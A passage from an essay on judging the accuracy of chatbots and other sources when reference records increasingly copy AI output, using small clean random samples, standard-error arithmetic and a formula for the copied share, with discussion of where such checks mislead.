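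Goldman thinks a source's track record may be a layperson's best evidence, and it remains useful where events or independent checks settle the claims. If the layperson has to look up the answers in a record that copies the source, the track record is only another measure of whether the two agree.

### Records the source could not have influenced

Some records are safe because they are old. A printed encyclopedia from 1990 contains no chatbot writing, and the same is true of nearly every web page archived before late 2022, including old versions of Wikipedia articles.

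New copying doesn't damage these older entries. Suppose a record has a million entries and gains 100,000 a year, all copied from a chatbot. After five years, a third of the entries are copies, but the original million are as useful as before. However, they can't be used to check claims about anything that happened during those five years, because every entry about that period is a copy.

Newer entries can also be safe to check against if the checker knows where they came from. A thermometer reading with a log, a court's own copy of its judgment and a taped interview all have a traceable origin. Labels can also help a checker exclude entries. Korean Wikipedia's translation tool tags every edit made with it, so a checker can set those articles aside.

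A checker can judge the source's accuracy from a fairly small sample of the record, provided the checker draws it at random and can establish the truth of each item without relying on the source. The sceptic is right that people can't tell where most entries came from, even with an AI-text detector, but this method doesn't require sorting the whole record by origin.

### What 100 clean items can show

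Suppose a source is right 90% of the time. A checker picks 100 of its claims at random and settles each one independently, by finding the original document or asking an eyewitness. The standard error, the typical distance between the share correct in such a sample and the true accuracy, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03.

The estimate will therefore usually fall within about three percentage points of 90%, and within six points about 95% of the time. The size of the record makes practically no difference, and neither does the copied share, because the checker never uses the polluted entries. The checker would need 400 items to halve the error.

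If the checks are independent but right only 95% of the time, correcting for their mistakes raises the standard error from three points to about four.

Zhang and colleagues used a sample of this kind to test how well two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell whether translations into Lean were faithful. Three people, working blind, reviewed the translations of 60 randomly chosen statements, one of which was missing. The AI verdict also took account of whether Lean accepted the code. It matched the majority of the reviewers in 54 of the remaining 59 cases, or 92%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 96%, but that is enough to show that the judges did much better than guessing.

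A clean sample can also reveal how much of a record copies the source. Call the source's agreement with the whole record A_all and its agreement with the clean items A_clean. Copied entries always agree with the source, and the others agree as often as the clean items do, so

A_all = *c* + (1 − *c*) × A_clean,

which rearranges to

*c* = (A_all − A_clean) / (1 − A_clean).

Suppose a source agrees with 86% of the whole record but only 59% of the clean items. The copied share is then (0.86 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.66. Copied items never contradict the source, so all the disagreements come from independent items. The source contradicts 41% of the clean items but only 14% of the whole record, so only about a third of the record (14/41) can be independent.

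If the clean items are right 95% of the time, the clean score shows that the source is right only about 60% of the time, not the 90% its overall score might suggest.

With 100 clean items and a large record, the standard error of this estimate of *c* is about four percentage points. The method is less precise for accurate sources because they produce fewer disagreements. If the source scored 0.93 overall and 0.86 on the clean items, the estimate of *c* would be 0.5, with a standard error of about 12 points.

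### When a clean sample misleads

These calculations assume that the clean items are typical of the rest. Items from old archives often aren't typical, because they tend to concern well-known subjects, and a language model has probably seen many of them in training. Suppose the source in the last example would match 59% of typical clean items, but the checker uses famous ones, and the source matches 80% of those. The formula then gives a copied share of 0.30 instead of 0.66, and the source appears to be right 83% of the time instead of 60%.

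Difficult items cause the opposite mistake. If the checker picks entries that people have disputed, a source might score 0.59 on those and 0.86 on the whole record even if nobody has copied anything. The formula would still give a copied share of 0.66. Sometimes the error is obvious because the result is impossible. For example, a source that scores 0.95 on easy clean items and 0.86 overall would have a copied share of −1.8.

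A sample also fails if the source or its developer knows which items the checker will use. A developer could correct only those 100 answers, and the source would appear perfect. The checker can prevent this by drawing the items after the source has answered, or by keeping them secret. But if the items are secret, outsiders can't repeat the test. *Formal Conjectures* raises this objection to benchmarks with private questions.

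Accuracy can also vary by subject. Suppose a chatbot is right on 98% of science questions and 60% of questions about local politicians, and that nine in ten questions are about science and the rest are about local politicians. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, and a random sample of 100 questions would estimate that well. But only about ten of the 100 would concern local politicians, so the estimate of its accuracy on them would have a standard error of about 15 points. Readers who care about a particular subject need a separate sample of questions on it.

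### The sceptic's reply

Even if the arithmetic is right, one can still doubt that anyone will do the checking. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking 100 items in each of 20 subjects would take 1,000 hours. The chatbot answers the same 2,000 questions in minutes, and its developer may replace it with a new version before the checkers finish.

Clean checks also go out of date. An archive from 2021 can't be used to check a chatbot's answer about who runs a town today, and a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. Even a validated judge can become unreliable. Zhang and colleagues later had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that Lean had accepted as well formed, but a review found real errors in only four of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so the review was not fully independent. In nine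 cases, however, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

The sceptic's best point is that very few of the people who rely on a source will have checked it themselves. The others will have to trust a newspaper's report of the check or a chatbot's summary of it.

Reputation can still track accuracy to some extent. Goldman argues that once laypeople have confirmed a few experts' abilities from outcomes they can see, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Checkers can publish their evidence after the test so that strangers can repeat some of the checks. If 20 of the 100 published checks were wrong, someone who repeated ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the errors. A Lean proof is even easier to recheck because anyone with a computer can run it again, although understanding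 the statement it proves takes expertise.

All of these answers need somebody to do the checking. Companies will pay to find out whether a model writes good code, and mathematicians will read the statement of a theorem they care about. People are much less likely to commission 100 clean checks on the mayors of small towns. A reader who finds that the chatbot and the encyclopedia agree on a subject like that may have no way to tell whether either is accurate.
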